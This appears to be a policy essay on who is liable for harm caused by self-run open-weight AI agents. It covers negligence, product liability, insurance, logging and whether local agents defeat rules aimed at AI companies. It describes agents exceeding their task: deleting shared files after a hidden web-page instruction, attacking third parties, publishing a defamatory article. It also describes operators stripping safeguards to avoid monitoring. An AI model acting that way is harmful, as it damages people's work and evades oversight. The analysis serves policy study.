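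Gardhouse and colleagues describe a "many-hands problem", in which several companies contribute to an agent and none knows enough to take responsibility for it. With the software company's agent, for example, Alibaba knows how it trained the model, the software company knows what it changed, and the customer knows what the agent did. The hobbyist's problem is simpler because she chose every component and holds every record, though she knows no more than the customer about the model's training.

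They add that splitting enforcement between national authorities and the EU's AI Office could delay action against agents, and that governments struggle to pay for the necessary expertise. They analyze the Act's text and institutions, so they cannot show how regulators will behave in practice. Even a well-funded authority would struggle to police an agent that runs entirely locally, because product regulators mostly inspect what companies sell and the hobbyist running the agent isn't selling anything.

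### Negligence and the autonomy defence

An operator who has no duties under the AI Act can still be liable for negligence. The victim generally has to prove that the operator owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby caused the kind of damage the law compensates.

Suppose the hobbyist lets her agent change a shared project's files, and the agent deletes them after reading a web page with a hidden instruction to do so. The victim could point out that the hobbyist left sandboxing off and let the agent run commands without approval. The hobbyist could reply that these were OpenClaw's default settings. That might make her mistake more understandable, but a court could still find that a reasonable person would have changed them before giving the agent access to other people's work.

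Courts have decided few cases about agents, so nobody can be sure which precautions they will expect. Courts would probably expect more of the recruiting firm than of the hobbyist, because the firm uses the agent professionally and can foresee the harm of rejecting someone unfairly. The company that sells the agent knows the most about its weaknesses and can warn many customers at once. Government warnings and the framework's documentation make it harder for any of the three to argue that a well-known danger was unforeseeable.

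Under California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI cannot avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The wording covers all three operators and the model's developer, whether the model is hosted or downloaded.

However, AB 316 does not make anyone automatically liable. The victim still has to prove the rest of the claim, and the defendant can still argue that somebody else was partly to blame or that no reasonable person could have foreseen the harm. When an agent behaves strangely, this foreseeability argument could be quite close to the barred argument that the agent acted by itself, and courts will have to distinguish them.

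Negligence law also leaves some harms without a remedy. Courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses between strangers. Many computer crime laws require intent, which is hard to prove against an operator who only gave an agent a vague task. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, but that experts doubt US law covers rogue agents. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, argues that legislators need to change the law before AI companies will have to answer for what their systems do.

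### Product liability

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer must compensate people for damage caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. The directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

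The software company is the only one of the three operators that is clearly a manufacturer. If a defect in its agent wiped family photographs from the laptop of a customer's employee, the employee could claim compensation from the company. The company could not avoid liability by blaming OpenClaw or Qwen, because a manufacturer is also liable for defective components that it builds into its product.

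The directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who writes a faulty skill for OpenClaw and gives it away is therefore not liable under these rules. The supply becomes commercial if the supplier charges a price, or asks for personal data and uses it for anything beyond improving the software's security or compatibility. Alibaba's position is less clear, because it gives Qwen away but the free models may bring customers to its paid services.

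Even where the directive applies, it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner did not use for professional purposes. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss are not covered on their own. An applicant whom the agent unfairly rejected would have to use employment or data protection law. Scott Shambaugh, the target of MJ Rathbun's article, would probably have needed defamation law.

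The directive helps victims with evidence. Once a victim has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant records. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the manufacturer may try to disprove this. These rules give manufacturers a reason to keep reliable logs, but they help little when an agent runs on a customer's machine and sends no records back.

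### Would US proposals reach the developer of a downloaded model?

A discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would create a US federal safety regime for advanced AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This rule would be easy to apply to a hosted model. If Anthropic's model broke into a stranger's computer while performing an innocent task on Anthropic's servers, the stranger could sue Anthropic.

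The clause is harder to apply to a downloaded model. A court would have to decide whether a copy on someone else's computer is still the developer's model, and whether it remains so after fine-tuning. It would also have to decide whose intentions count, because an operator who tells an agent to commit fraud intends the result even if the developer does not. The clause could most convincingly cover an unmodified model that unexpectedly attacks a third party while its operator is doing something lawful.

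Liability may also depend on the type of model. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would set requirements for frontier AI, with civil penalties for violations and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. If the liability clause has the same scope, it might cover Ergo, Amazon's largest open-weight model, but probably not the much smaller Qwen3.6 27B. An American victim would also find it easier to collect damages from Amazon than from a Chinese developer with few American assets. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

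Other proposals divide responsibility differently. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both the operators and the developers of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Because it covers operators, the bill would fill a gap in the law on self-run agents. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act concentrates on developers and would make it easier for third parties to sue them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

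Under the AI LEAD Act, someone who uses an AI system would count as its developer after substantially modifying it or intentionally misusing it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. The software company in the example, or an operator who stripped out a model's safeguards, could then face the same claims as an original developer, including for defective design and failure to warn. This seems fairer than making Alibaba answer for changes it did not make, although it leaves a victim dependent on the person who made them.

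Some legislators and commentators would go further and impose strict liability, which applies regardless of fault. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, compares it with the law on dangerous animals. In many places, a tiger's owner must pay for the injuries it causes, however careful the owner was. An open-weight agent has no single equivalent of the tiger's owner, because the operator runs it and decides where it may act, while the developer created it and may have given copies to millions of people.

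Kahn warns that strict liability for developers could curtail open-source AI. A company that hosts a model can raise its prices to cover expected claims, but one that publishes weights receives nothing from most users, so even a small risk per copy could add up to more than it can afford. Supporters can answer that a developer should not release a model if nobody can afford to pay for the harm it is likely to cause, and that the rule exists to prevent such releases. That answer is strongest for models that enable catastrophic harm. For ordinary models, the developer would pay for its users' wrongdoing while society received most of the benefits of free software.

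In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects the administration's reliance on liability to lead to disputes over who pays. With open-weight agents, developers and operators can blame each other, and the victim may be unable to prove whether the model, the framework or the operator's instructions caused the harmful action.

### What governments have done about OpenClaw

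A few authorities have addressed self-run agents directly, mostly with warnings. On 5 February 2026, a cybersecurity platform run by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology warned that badly configured OpenClaw installations could lead to attacks and data leaks. It advised operators to check whether their agents were exposed to the internet and to tighten access controls. In March it published a list of six things to do and six to avoid, which advised operators to use the latest official version and give the agent as few permissions as possible, among other things.

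That advice did not forbid people from running OpenClaw, but restrictions came through employers. Bloomberg reported in March that state agencies and state-owned companies, including large banks, had received notices against installing it on office computers. Around the same time, the Longgang district of Shenzhen proposed subsidies for businesses that built on OpenClaw. The authorities wanted companies to develop the technology but also wanted to keep it away from sensitive systems.

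In South Korea, private employers imposed the best-known restrictions. The technology companies Naver, Kakao and Karrot told staff in February not to use OpenClaw on work devices. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January, but it mainly regulates businesses that develop AI or use it to offer products and services. A person who runs an agent for herself is not such a business, so she is in much the same position as the hobbyist in Europe.

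An employer can enforce a ban because it administers its computers and can dismiss people who disobey. Such bans reduce the danger to banks and government offices without requiring anyone to search private homes. They cannot stop an employee from running an agent on her own laptop in the evening or protect strangers whom that agent might harm.

### Rewarding operators who take precautions

Chan and colleagues suggest taking an operator's safeguards into account when assigning liability. In the simplest version, a court could treat compliance with a published standard as evidence of reasonable care. A stronger version, a safe harbour, would protect an operator who complied from some claims altogether. For a home agent, the standard might require sandboxing, approval before consequential actions, spending limits and a working log.

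Ohio already has a similar rule for data breaches. Since 2018, a business that follows a recognised cybersecurity framework has had a defence against certain claims that poor security caused a breach. The rule gives companies a reason to adopt precautions without making them compulsory, and a clearer target than a general duty to be reasonable.

The proposed RISE Act would offer developers a safe harbour instead. VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* explains that a developer would have to publish information about a model's training, evaluation, limitations and known failures, and update it within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a flaw. The developer would lose the protection if it missed the deadline or acted recklessly. Doctors and lawyers would remain responsible for how they used AI in their work. The safe harbour would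 not cover non-professional uses, so it would not protect a hobbyist or give her a reason to install safeguards.

A safe harbour for operators could reward settings that look safe but do little. OpenClaw changes quickly, so a standard written in January might not cover a new type of attack by June. Victims would then bear losses even though better precautions were available. Treating compliance as evidence of reasonable care, rather than as complete protection, would avoid some of this problem because a court could still ask whether the operator had ignored an obvious danger. But operators would then have less certainty, and so less incentive to comply.

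Neither version would influence someone who wants the agent to do harm. Reduced liability is most useful for people like the hobbyist, who would take precautions if told which ones mattered.

### Mandatory logs

A law could require everyone who runs an agent to keep a record of its actions, as the AI Act will for high-risk systems. The record would help a court decide whether the operator ordered a harmful action, an attacker planted the instruction, or the model produced the action without being instructed to. An honest operator might welcome this, since logs could prove she was not to blame.

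An operator can delete or rewrite a log on her own disk. A partial remedy is to include in each entry a hash of the previous one and regularly send the latest hash to an outside timestamping service. If she later changed an old entry, the hashes would no longer match. The service would receive only hashes, so the contents of the log would stay private. But this method cannot reveal actions the agent never logged or entries that were false from the start.

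In many legal systems, a judge may also draw an unfavourable conclusion when a party destroys evidence it had a duty to keep. A logging law would create that duty, so a hobbyist who deleted her agent's records after an accident would have a weaker defence. The law would still intrude on private life, because a personal agent's log may contain medical letters and family messages. Limiting the duty to actions that affect other people, such as payments, publications and changes to shared systems, would exclude much of that material.

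### Operators who cannot pay

A court order to pay damages is worth little if the operator has no money, and the threat of one deters her less. Suppose a hobbyist owns $20,000 and her agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 million in damage. The expected damage is $10,000 a year, but she can lose only what she owns, so her expected loss is $200. A precaution that costs $1,000 and cuts the chance to 0.1% would prevent $9,000 of expected damage but save her only $180. If victims could identify the operator in only one case in four, the precaution would save her $45.

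Compulsory insurance could correct this. An insurer that had to cover the full $1 million would charge at least $10,000 a year without the precaution and about $1,000 with it. Spending $1,000 on the precaution would then save the hobbyist about $9,000 in premiums. The insurer would also be able to pay the victim. These figures are invented, and the risk from most home agents must be far smaller, but the same reasoning applies whenever the possible damage exceeds what the operator owns.

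The calculation assumes the insurer knows whether she has taken the precaution. But the insurer cannot see into her computer, and she can change the model or turn off approvals after buying the policy. If the insurer charged everyone the same, she would have no financial reason to be careful. The insurer could ask for attestation or inspect the logs after a claim, but either would give her less privacy.

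Insurers also have little experience to help them estimate the risk. Since January 2026, standard policy wording in the United States has let them exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. Many could be cautious because a single flaw in an open-weight model might cause thousands of claims at once. Requiring insurance that hardly anyone sells would in effect ban law-abiding people from running these agents.

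A limited requirement seems more practical. Governments could require insurance for companies that sell agents or run many of them, and for anyone whose agent controls dangerous equipment. These operators are easier to find, and the cost would be small compared with their business. The hobbyist who fixes bugs could rely on her household liability insurance if it covered the agent. Some policies might cover accidents caused by an agent, but not business use or deliberate harm.

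### Operators who are unknown or abroad

Insurance for known operators does not help the victim of an agent that nobody can trace. EU motor insurance law requires every member state to have a body that compensates people injured by uninsured or unidentified vehicles. Governments could create a similar fund for agents and finance it from insurance premiums or a charge on companies that sell agent software and computing services.

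A fund would have more trouble verifying claims than one for road accidents. A person hit by a car can usually show that a car was involved, but the victim of a local agent may be unable to show that the harm came from an agent and not a human. The fund would have to either compensate victims of ordinary hackers too or demand proof that many victims of agents could not provide. Careful operators and their suppliers would also be paying for people who ignored the rules, and the fund would do nothing to deter an operator who expected to remain anonymous.

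The law can be hard to enforce against an operator abroad, even when her identity is known. The AI Act can apply to providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output inside it, so a European authority may have the right to fine a foreign company but no practical way to collect the fine. Private victims can have the same trouble enforcing court judgments. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention makes it easier to enforce judgments between participating countries, but it excludes defamation and privacy claims, which cover two of the harms an agent can most easily cause across borders.

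Some remedies do not require the operator's cooperation. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, anyone can notify a hosting service of illegal content, and the service risks liability if it knows of the content and leaves it online. Someone defamed by an agent could use this procedure without knowing who runs the agent or where. A bank can freeze a suspicious payment while the police look for its sender. These steps can limit the damage, but the victim still needs an identifiable defendant, an insurer or a fund to recover any money.

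## Do these agents make rules aimed at AI companies unenforceable?

Agents on private computers weaken rules aimed at AI companies, but those rules can still prevent a good deal of harm. How much they prevent depends mainly on how many people switch to a local agent after a company stops them, and how many of those people then succeed. There is little evidence on either number.

### The critics' argument

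The argument against such rules has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Capable weights are public, and nobody can recall them.
2. Operators can remove the labels and safeguards that come with a model.
3. People who intend harm will choose agents that nobody can monitor.
4. Rules on model companies therefore burden people who obey the law and miss the dangerous ones.

Different authors support different parts of this argument. For the first premise, Grogan (2026) writes in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that no company can revoke an open-weight model by changing its policy or ending a contract. He compares open weights to encryption software, which the US government tried to control until open-source versions had spread too widely.

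The second premise is central to Sokhansanj's 2025 paper on "local AI", which argues that technical safeguards fail once users control the code. Regulators could find out what a local model is doing only by monitoring people's computers, which he considers impractical and a violation of their rights. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls a developer's usage policy for public weights "a document, not a control". Operators can avoid labels just as easily. Tse and colleagues explain that a hosting company can label a model's output while generating it, but an operator can run the same model without that step.

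For the third premise, Bollinger and colleagues write that a motivated person could choose a fully local agent to avoid detection by regulators. The conclusion resembles a complaint by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argue that when governments restrict what AI companies may release, the burden falls on people who make tools rather than on people who misuse them.

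None of these authors concludes that rules on companies are pointless. Sokhansanj wants additional safeguards designed for local AI. Grogan thinks open weights strengthen governments, because a state that holds the weights does not depend on a company's goodwill. Kapoor and Narayanan oppose restricting releases but regret that the US government has not acted on transparency and auditing.

The claim that rules on AI companies achieve nothing would be true only if nearly everyone the rules stopped could switch to a local agent and do the same harm. A weaker claim, that the rules leave a gap that grows as open-weight models improve, requires only that some people can switch.

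In the EU AI Act, for example, the most specific and demanding duties to prevent misuse fall on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. By the earlier estimate, Qwen3.6 27B, the model behind the agent that fixed the date bug, falls below the Act's training-compute threshold for systemic risk. Those duties therefore probably do not apply to it, even before an operator changes anything.

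### How well the premises hold up

The first premise is true of weights that developers have already published, but a rule can still apply to the next model before its developer publishes it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) argues that a developer's actions before release matter more because release is irreversible.

Many rules also concern what companies do with models they have not released. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July belonged to OpenAI and were taking part in a test. A law on how companies run such tests would be just as useful if every hobbyist ran an agent locally.

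As for the second premise, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, though highly motivated malicious people remain a concern. Lack of incentive matters more than lack of skill, since anyone can download a model whose safeguards someone else has already removed. An operator who wants her agent to fix bugs has no reason to look for such a model, so whatever the developer trained into the original will probably still be there.

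A rule on developers can affect even a fully local agent, because the operator downloads a model that the developer has trained. Suppose a law required developers to train models to ignore instructions hidden in web pages. Alibaba would never see the operator's agent, but her copy of Qwen would be less likely to follow a hidden instruction to delete a project's files. This protection would be imperfect, and she could accidentally weaken it by training the model further.

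Protection of this kind matters because, as CFG notes, open-weight models also create risks beyond intentional misuse. Tse and colleagues describe how accidents can spread when many applications use the same few open models, since one flaw can cause failures in all of them. Careful work before release is therefore more valuable for an open model than for a hosted one, which its host can repair later.

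Sokhansanj also proposes an "ethical runtime environment" for well-meaning operators, an optional program around the model that enforces limits the user chooses. A therapist could block content that might harm vulnerable patients, and a researcher could turn on logging. The program would not stop an operator who wants to cause harm, because they could switch it off.

The third premise is the hardest to test. Some dangerous groups have used hosted models even though they could have downloaded others. Sokhansanj cites a February 2024 report by Microsoft and OpenAI, which found that groups backed by states such as Russia and North Korea had tried to use GPT-4 to study security flaws, deceive people and write code. These groups presumably chose GPT-4 because it was better than the open-weight models of the time, but that advantage has since shrunk.

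Known cases like this one also give a biased picture, because companies can detect misuse only on their own services. A group that used a downloaded model would not have appeared in the report. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that researchers struggle to track how people use open-weight models. CFG had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse of these models by February 2026, but warned against treating this as evidence of safety.

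Some people may need both an open-weight model and a hosted one. In one study that Sokhansanj describes, researchers showed that an uncensored model could draft ransomware and that more capable models with safeguards could then turn the draft into a working program. A hosting company might catch the second step, although a request to repair code can look innocent. People should need hosted models less as open-weight models improve.

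The burden on law-abiding people depends on the rule. A requirement to test a model before release mostly costs the developer money. Broad refusals to answer questions about hacking also hinder defenders. Hugging Face's investigators switched to a downloaded model in July because the safeguards on hosted ones interfered with their work, so controls can drive the people they are meant to protect away from hosted models.

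### How many people would have to switch?

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restrictions can move AI use to places where nobody can audit it. He cites a 2025 Gartner survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. He also cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

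Both examples show people getting around restrictions, but neither shows them moving from hosted models to local agents. The public tools in the survey were probably mostly hosted services, which can keep records even when the employer cannot see them. The smuggling figure does not count the buyers who gave up or settled for weaker chips.

An invented example shows how often people would have to switch from hosted to local agents for the strong claim to hold. Suppose people make 100 attempts to do harm with agents, 90 with hosted agents and ten with local ones, and all would succeed if nobody interfered. The hosting companies' controls stop 72 of the 90. People retry 24 of the blocked attempts with local agents, and half of those succeed.

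The controls still prevent 60 harmful acts, which is the 72 they stopped minus the 12 that succeeded elsewhere. The remaining 40 consist of 18 hosted attempts that the controls missed, the ten that were local from the start, and the 12 that moved. In general:

harm prevented = attempts stopped × (1 − share that move × share of those that succeed)

Here that is 72 × (1 − 1/3 × 1/2) = 60. The table changes the assumptions.

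| Invented scenario | Attempts stopped | Move to local agents | Succeed there | Harmful acts prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 72 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
| Local agents become good enough that every attempt that moves succeeds | 72 | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| Everyone moves, and half succeed | 72 | 72 | 36 | 36 |
| Everyone moves, and everyone succeeds | 72 | 72 | 72 | 0 |
| Only 30 of the 100 attempts start on hosted agents | 24 | 8 | 4 | 20 |

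If every harmful act does equal damage, the benefit falls to zero only when everyone moves and everyone succeeds. That is an extreme assumption, because some people will give up, lack the hardware or make mistakes. But both the share of people who move and the share of those who succeed will rise as local agents become more capable and easier to install, so the 60 in the first row would probably shrink over time.

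The last row illustrates the weak claim. The controls still stop 80% of hosted attempts, but they prevent only a third as much harm as before because most attempts never reach a hosting company.

Counting acts equally also hides the most serious problem, which is that the acts that moved could do more damage than the others. If each of the 12 did six times as much damage as an ordinary act, they would cancel out the benefit of stopping the other attempts. An agent might do that much damage if it ran for weeks because no company could close its account. One catastrophic attack could outweigh everything else in the table. The strong claim is therefore more plausible for rare, catastrophic harms than for common ones such as fraud.

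The example leaves out two other drawbacks of the controls: legitimate requests refused by mistake, and information lost when someone the company stops moves to a private computer. The company may be able to warn the police or other companies, but it can no longer follow what that person does.

Gomes would reduce switching by pairing restrictions with good supervised alternatives, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud services. This could attract researchers and small businesses that need cheap computing power, but he accepts that people who want to avoid oversight would still leave. He would prefer to let weights circulate and have checks built into the chips that run them. Such checks would take years to reach most operators, whose existing graphics cards would keep working without them.

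### What defenders can do with a few months

A rule that eventually fails can still be worthwhile if it gives people time to prepare. In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this time an "adaptation buffer", the period between a dangerous ability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its arrival in models that anyone can get. Defenders then know roughly what is coming.

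Toner notes that training the best model of the day keeps getting more expensive, while reaching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. She concludes that a government can monitor the few companies at the frontier for a long time, but cannot indefinitely keep a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, out of everyone else's hands. She compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

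The length of the buffer depends on the attacker's hardware. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and GLM-5.3 was released in August, so defenders had about four months before people with access to a data centre could use a strong hacking model without supervision. If a model that fits on a gaming graphics card matches GLM-5.3 around March 2027, as the earlier rough projection suggests, defenders will have had about 11 months before people can run a similarly capable agent at home.

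Four months is enough for some kinds of preparation. A large software company can use a restricted model to find flaws in its own code, repair them and send out an update. It can also shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it to users, the same delay that let GLM-5.3 turn Firefox's fixes into attacks.

Other preparations take much longer. Hospitals and power companies often run old equipment that they cannot easily update, and may have to wait for next year's budget to replace it. Britain authorised its first Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, nearly 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and that was exceptionally fast. If an organisation needs 18 months to prepare and the buffer lasts six, it will be exposed for a year.

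Toner suggests that developers could lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases of new abilities, or researchers could do so by predicting those abilities earlier. Early prediction could add more time than a delay of a few months. Toner wrote in 2025 that the buffer for one biological danger had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Governments could have started then to screen synthetic DNA orders more strictly and stockpile protective equipment.

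The buffer could also be shorter than expected. Toner notes that a new technique might make already downloaded models much better at hacking with almost no warning. Several dangerous abilities could also emerge at once. She thinks her strategy might fail under those conditions, but still prefers it to trying to restrict access forever.

The buffer is a good answer to the strong claim only if defenders use the time. If hospitals improve their security during a six-month delay, the delay reduces harm permanently. Otherwise, it mostly postpones the same attacks.

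### The comparison with file sharing

Copyright owners have faced a similar enforcement problem since the late 1990s. Napster helped people exchange music through a central index, so a court order was able to force it to close in 2001. Many users moved to file-sharing networks without a central index. The American record industry took legal action against about 35,000 people before abandoning the campaign in 2008, but file sharing continued.

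Copyright enforcement came to depend on large websites. Techdirt's *How The Spread Of Local AI Models Makes Copyright Enforcement Harder* (2026) argues that the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive assumed people would share material mainly through a few companies such as Google and Facebook. People who run models on their own computers can create new versions of protected works without those companies. Techdirt therefore expects local AI to undermine copyright rules much as critics expect it to undermine AI rules.

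This history supports the weak claim but not the strong one. Closing one service moved many users to others that were harder to control, but copyright holders could still use the law against companies that profited from copying. Copyright also gave legal services something to sell, and many listeners eventually paid for streaming because it was cheap and easier than searching for files. Convenience may likewise keep many people on hosted AI models.

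But a legal alternative, which can satisfy someone who wants music, won't satisfy someone who wants to rob a bank's customers. A record company can also survive a lot of illegal copying because each copy costs it little, while a single successful attack on a power grid could be a disaster. File sharers were also easier to find because they had to connect to one another, which let investigators record their network addresses. Someone running a model on a disconnected computer has no network traffic for investigators to trace.

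The comparison with file sharing is too pessimistic about AI in another respect. In file sharing, copying was the offence, and the copyright owner might never learn of it. Downloading an open-weight model is usually legal, and most harmful agents eventually have to affect someone other than the person running them. A bank can block a fraudulent payment and the victim can report it, even if nobody knows which model the agent used.

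### Strengthening society's defences

If dangerous abilities will spread anyway, governments can try to reduce the harm they cause. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues defined this aim as reducing the expected harm from an AI ability that has already spread to a given extent. They argued that controlling the spread becomes less practical as more companies develop advanced AI. Narayanan and Kapoor took a similar position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025.

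Resilience is now the main alternative to relying on AI companies. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They would keep other defences, and they support work on making models behave well.

Resilience is society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In cybersecurity, measures that build it include faster updates, rewards for people who report flaws, and help for schools and hospitals that cannot afford experts. An attacker would need materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information to cause a biological disaster, so suppliers can check who is ordering what. These measures work equally well against a hosted agent, a fully local agent and a human working alone, so nobody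 can avoid them by changing models.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites automated tools for finding software flaws as a precedent. These tools have outperformed humans for years, and anyone, including attackers, can download them. Defenders still gained more from them because they knew their own systems better and could repair the flaws they found. The essay also describes earlier transitions as painful, citing 15-year-olds who once brought down leading shopping sites.

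GLM-5.3 may be a harder case than those programs. An automated search usually finds a fault, and an expert then has to work out how to exploit it. A model that also writes the attack removes much of that work. Zhang adds that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender has to protect every weak point. Defenders may also hesitate to let unreliable AI tools change critical systems. Zhang cites early polling of experts that suggests AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term.

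A second objection is that governments may not do the work that resilience requires. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that it takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the United States often manages badly. An order to one AI company is much simpler. This does not make the order more effective, but if a government never funds an ambitious resilience programme, a modest rule that it does enforce may prevent more harm.

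Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. But the costs then fall on hospitals, schools and taxpayers, who did not create the new danger. A charge on large AI developers could cover some of these costs, though it would be hard to collect from foreign companies that give their models away.

Resilience helps less against personal harms. A better-defended power grid would not have helped Scott Shambaugh, the target of MJ Rathbun's article, and no software update can undo a fake sexual image. Victims of these harms need websites that remove material quickly and a way to find the person responsible.

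Companies' controls and resilience can support each other. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders more time. They mainly object to relying on restriction alone, because one discovery that makes capable models cheap to train could defeat that policy and leave society unprepared.

### Should responsibility follow control?

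Buytaert still sees a role for rules, though he accepts that nobody can undo an open release. In his view, open weights divide control among several people, and the law should give each of them duties that match what they control. Developers would be responsible for testing and the decision to publish, repositories for showing where a model came from and whether its files are intact, agent builders for permissions and approvals, and users for deliberate misuse.

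Buytaert compares this to road safety. Carmakers have to meet safety standards, drivers need a licence, and in many American states a bar can be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who later injures someone. No single rule prevents every accident, but the others are still useful when one fails. He once favoured an agency that would approve software as regulators approve drugs, but he now thinks general-purpose models have too many uses for that.

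The principle gives sensible results in the bug-fixing example. The operator decided which files and accounts her agent could use and whether it needed approval, so she should usually be responsible if it deletes someone's work. Alibaba could not have changed those settings. But if the deletion was caused by a flaw in the model that Alibaba had concealed, Alibaba should share responsibility.

Assigning duties according to control works less well when the operator means to do harm. She controls the model, the framework, the permissions and the use, so nearly all the duties fall on the person least likely to obey them. The comparison with cars is also weakest here, because police can see a car and read its number plate, while an agent on a private computer may go unnoticed until it harms someone. Similarly, Gomes argues that liability gives businesses a reason to be careful but does little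 about misuse by people who are not running a business.

Dividing responsibility can also encourage people to leave the work to others. Sokhansanj describes research in which people at each stage of AI development assumed that someone earlier had dealt with the ethical problems or that someone later would. Buytaert's approach would therefore need to give each party precise duties. For example, a law might make the developer test for certain dangers and an agent's builder require approval for payments.

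Another difficulty is that a developer can reduce its control by publishing the weights. If responsibility depended only on the control that remained, a company could escape most duties by giving its model away, while a careful company that kept its model hosted would have more of them. Buytaert avoids this result by treating release as a decision the developer controls, but he does not say how much of the later harm the developer should be responsible for. A bartender can see that a customer is drunk, but a developer who publishes weights cannot see who downloads them and can know only that some of those people will misuse the model.
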